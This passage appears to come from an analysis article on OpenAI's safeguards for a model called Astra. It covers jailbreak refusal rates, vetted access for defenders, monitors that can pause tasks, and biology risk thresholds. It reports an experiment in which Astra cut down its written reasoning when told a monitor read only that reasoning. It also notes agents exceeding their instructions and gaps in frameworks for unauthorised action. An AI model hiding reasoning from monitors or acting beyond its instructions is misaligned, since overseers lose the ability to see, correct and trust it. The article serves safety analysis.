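One threshold triggered both sets of safeguards because misuse and autonomous action can rely on the same ability. An exploit that breaks out of a browser works equally well whether a criminal ordered it or an agent used it as a shortcut. OpenAI accordingly said its stronger protections cover harmful cyber actions "whether that’s due to misuse or misalignment".

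The safeguards themselves are still quite different. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would get past the refusals with a probability of

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

OpenAI therefore adds filters and bans accounts that keep trying. It also limits who can use Astra for advanced security work, starting with a small group of testers, then expanding to vetted defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to show that a flaw was exploitable, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%.

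The restriction hinders defenders, who often need to build an exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that the same abilities could make attackers more effective as well as help defenders fix weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

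Vetting customers does little to prevent an agent from taking unauthorised actions. A trustworthy hospital's agent can still go beyond its instructions, and the version the hospital gets through Daybreak Blue refuses less. Against this risk, OpenAI relies on alignment training and on monitors that read Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause a task. The monitors run alongside the agent, so some harm can happen before they pause the task. For some requests sent through OpenAI's API, they can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation.

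One experiment suggests that monitors are more reliable when they see a model's actions as well as its written reasoning. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy and told it that a monitor was reading only its written reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none, although nobody had told it to hide anything. A monitor that also saw its actions caught every attack.

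Under Google's framework, by contrast, a model with Astra's skills would presumably reach the cyber level, but Google would need safeguards against unauthorised actions during internal use only if the model also reached the stealth level or a research level. A model that was excellent at hacking but showed little sign of being able to evade oversight might reach neither. This is a real gap, because the Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI's own tests. A duty like OpenAI's, which depends on hacking ability alone, would close it.

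One drawback of a combined threshold is that a "Critical" rating doesn't show whether misuse or autonomy worries the company more. If a later model were just as good at hacking but much better aligned, its rating would be the same, even though the autonomy risk had shrunk. Developers could instead rate the ability once and report the remaining risk separately for each pathway.

### Whether biology is next

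OpenAI's Critical level for biology already has the same structure. It covers uplift for experts and also a model that can complete the whole process of making a biological threat "without human intervention". The second criterion would apply whether or not anyone had asked for the threat.

Even at the lower High level, OpenAI worries less about a single bad answer than about repeated, tailored help with problems at many steps, which it thinks an attacker would probably need. It designs its safeguards to interrupt that process. An agent that could do those steps itself would remove many of the points where a filter might block the attack or a frustrated novice might give up.

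Agents are improving at the parts of biology that are done on a computer. SecureBio tested a version of Astra that rarely refuses requests. When Astra rebuilt biological AI models from published papers, its versions reached 83% of the originals' performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had seen produce usable protein designs within the limits on time and computing power. But it was barely better than Sol on a test of getting around DNA suppliers' screening.

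OpenAI rated Astra below Critical for biology because it fell short on all four relevant tests. The tests require a model to predict biological results, such as how a mutation changes a protein. They bear on whether Astra could help an expert design something new, but none tests whether it could run a laboratory. However, after a workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, OpenAI listed laboratory automation among the main bottlenecks to watch.

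For now, uplift and autonomy overlap less in biology than in hacking because biology requires physical work. Automated laboratories that accept orders over the internet would narrow the difference, since an agent could order experiments directly. Their operators could still check who is ordering what, which would guard against both malicious customers and unsupervised agents.
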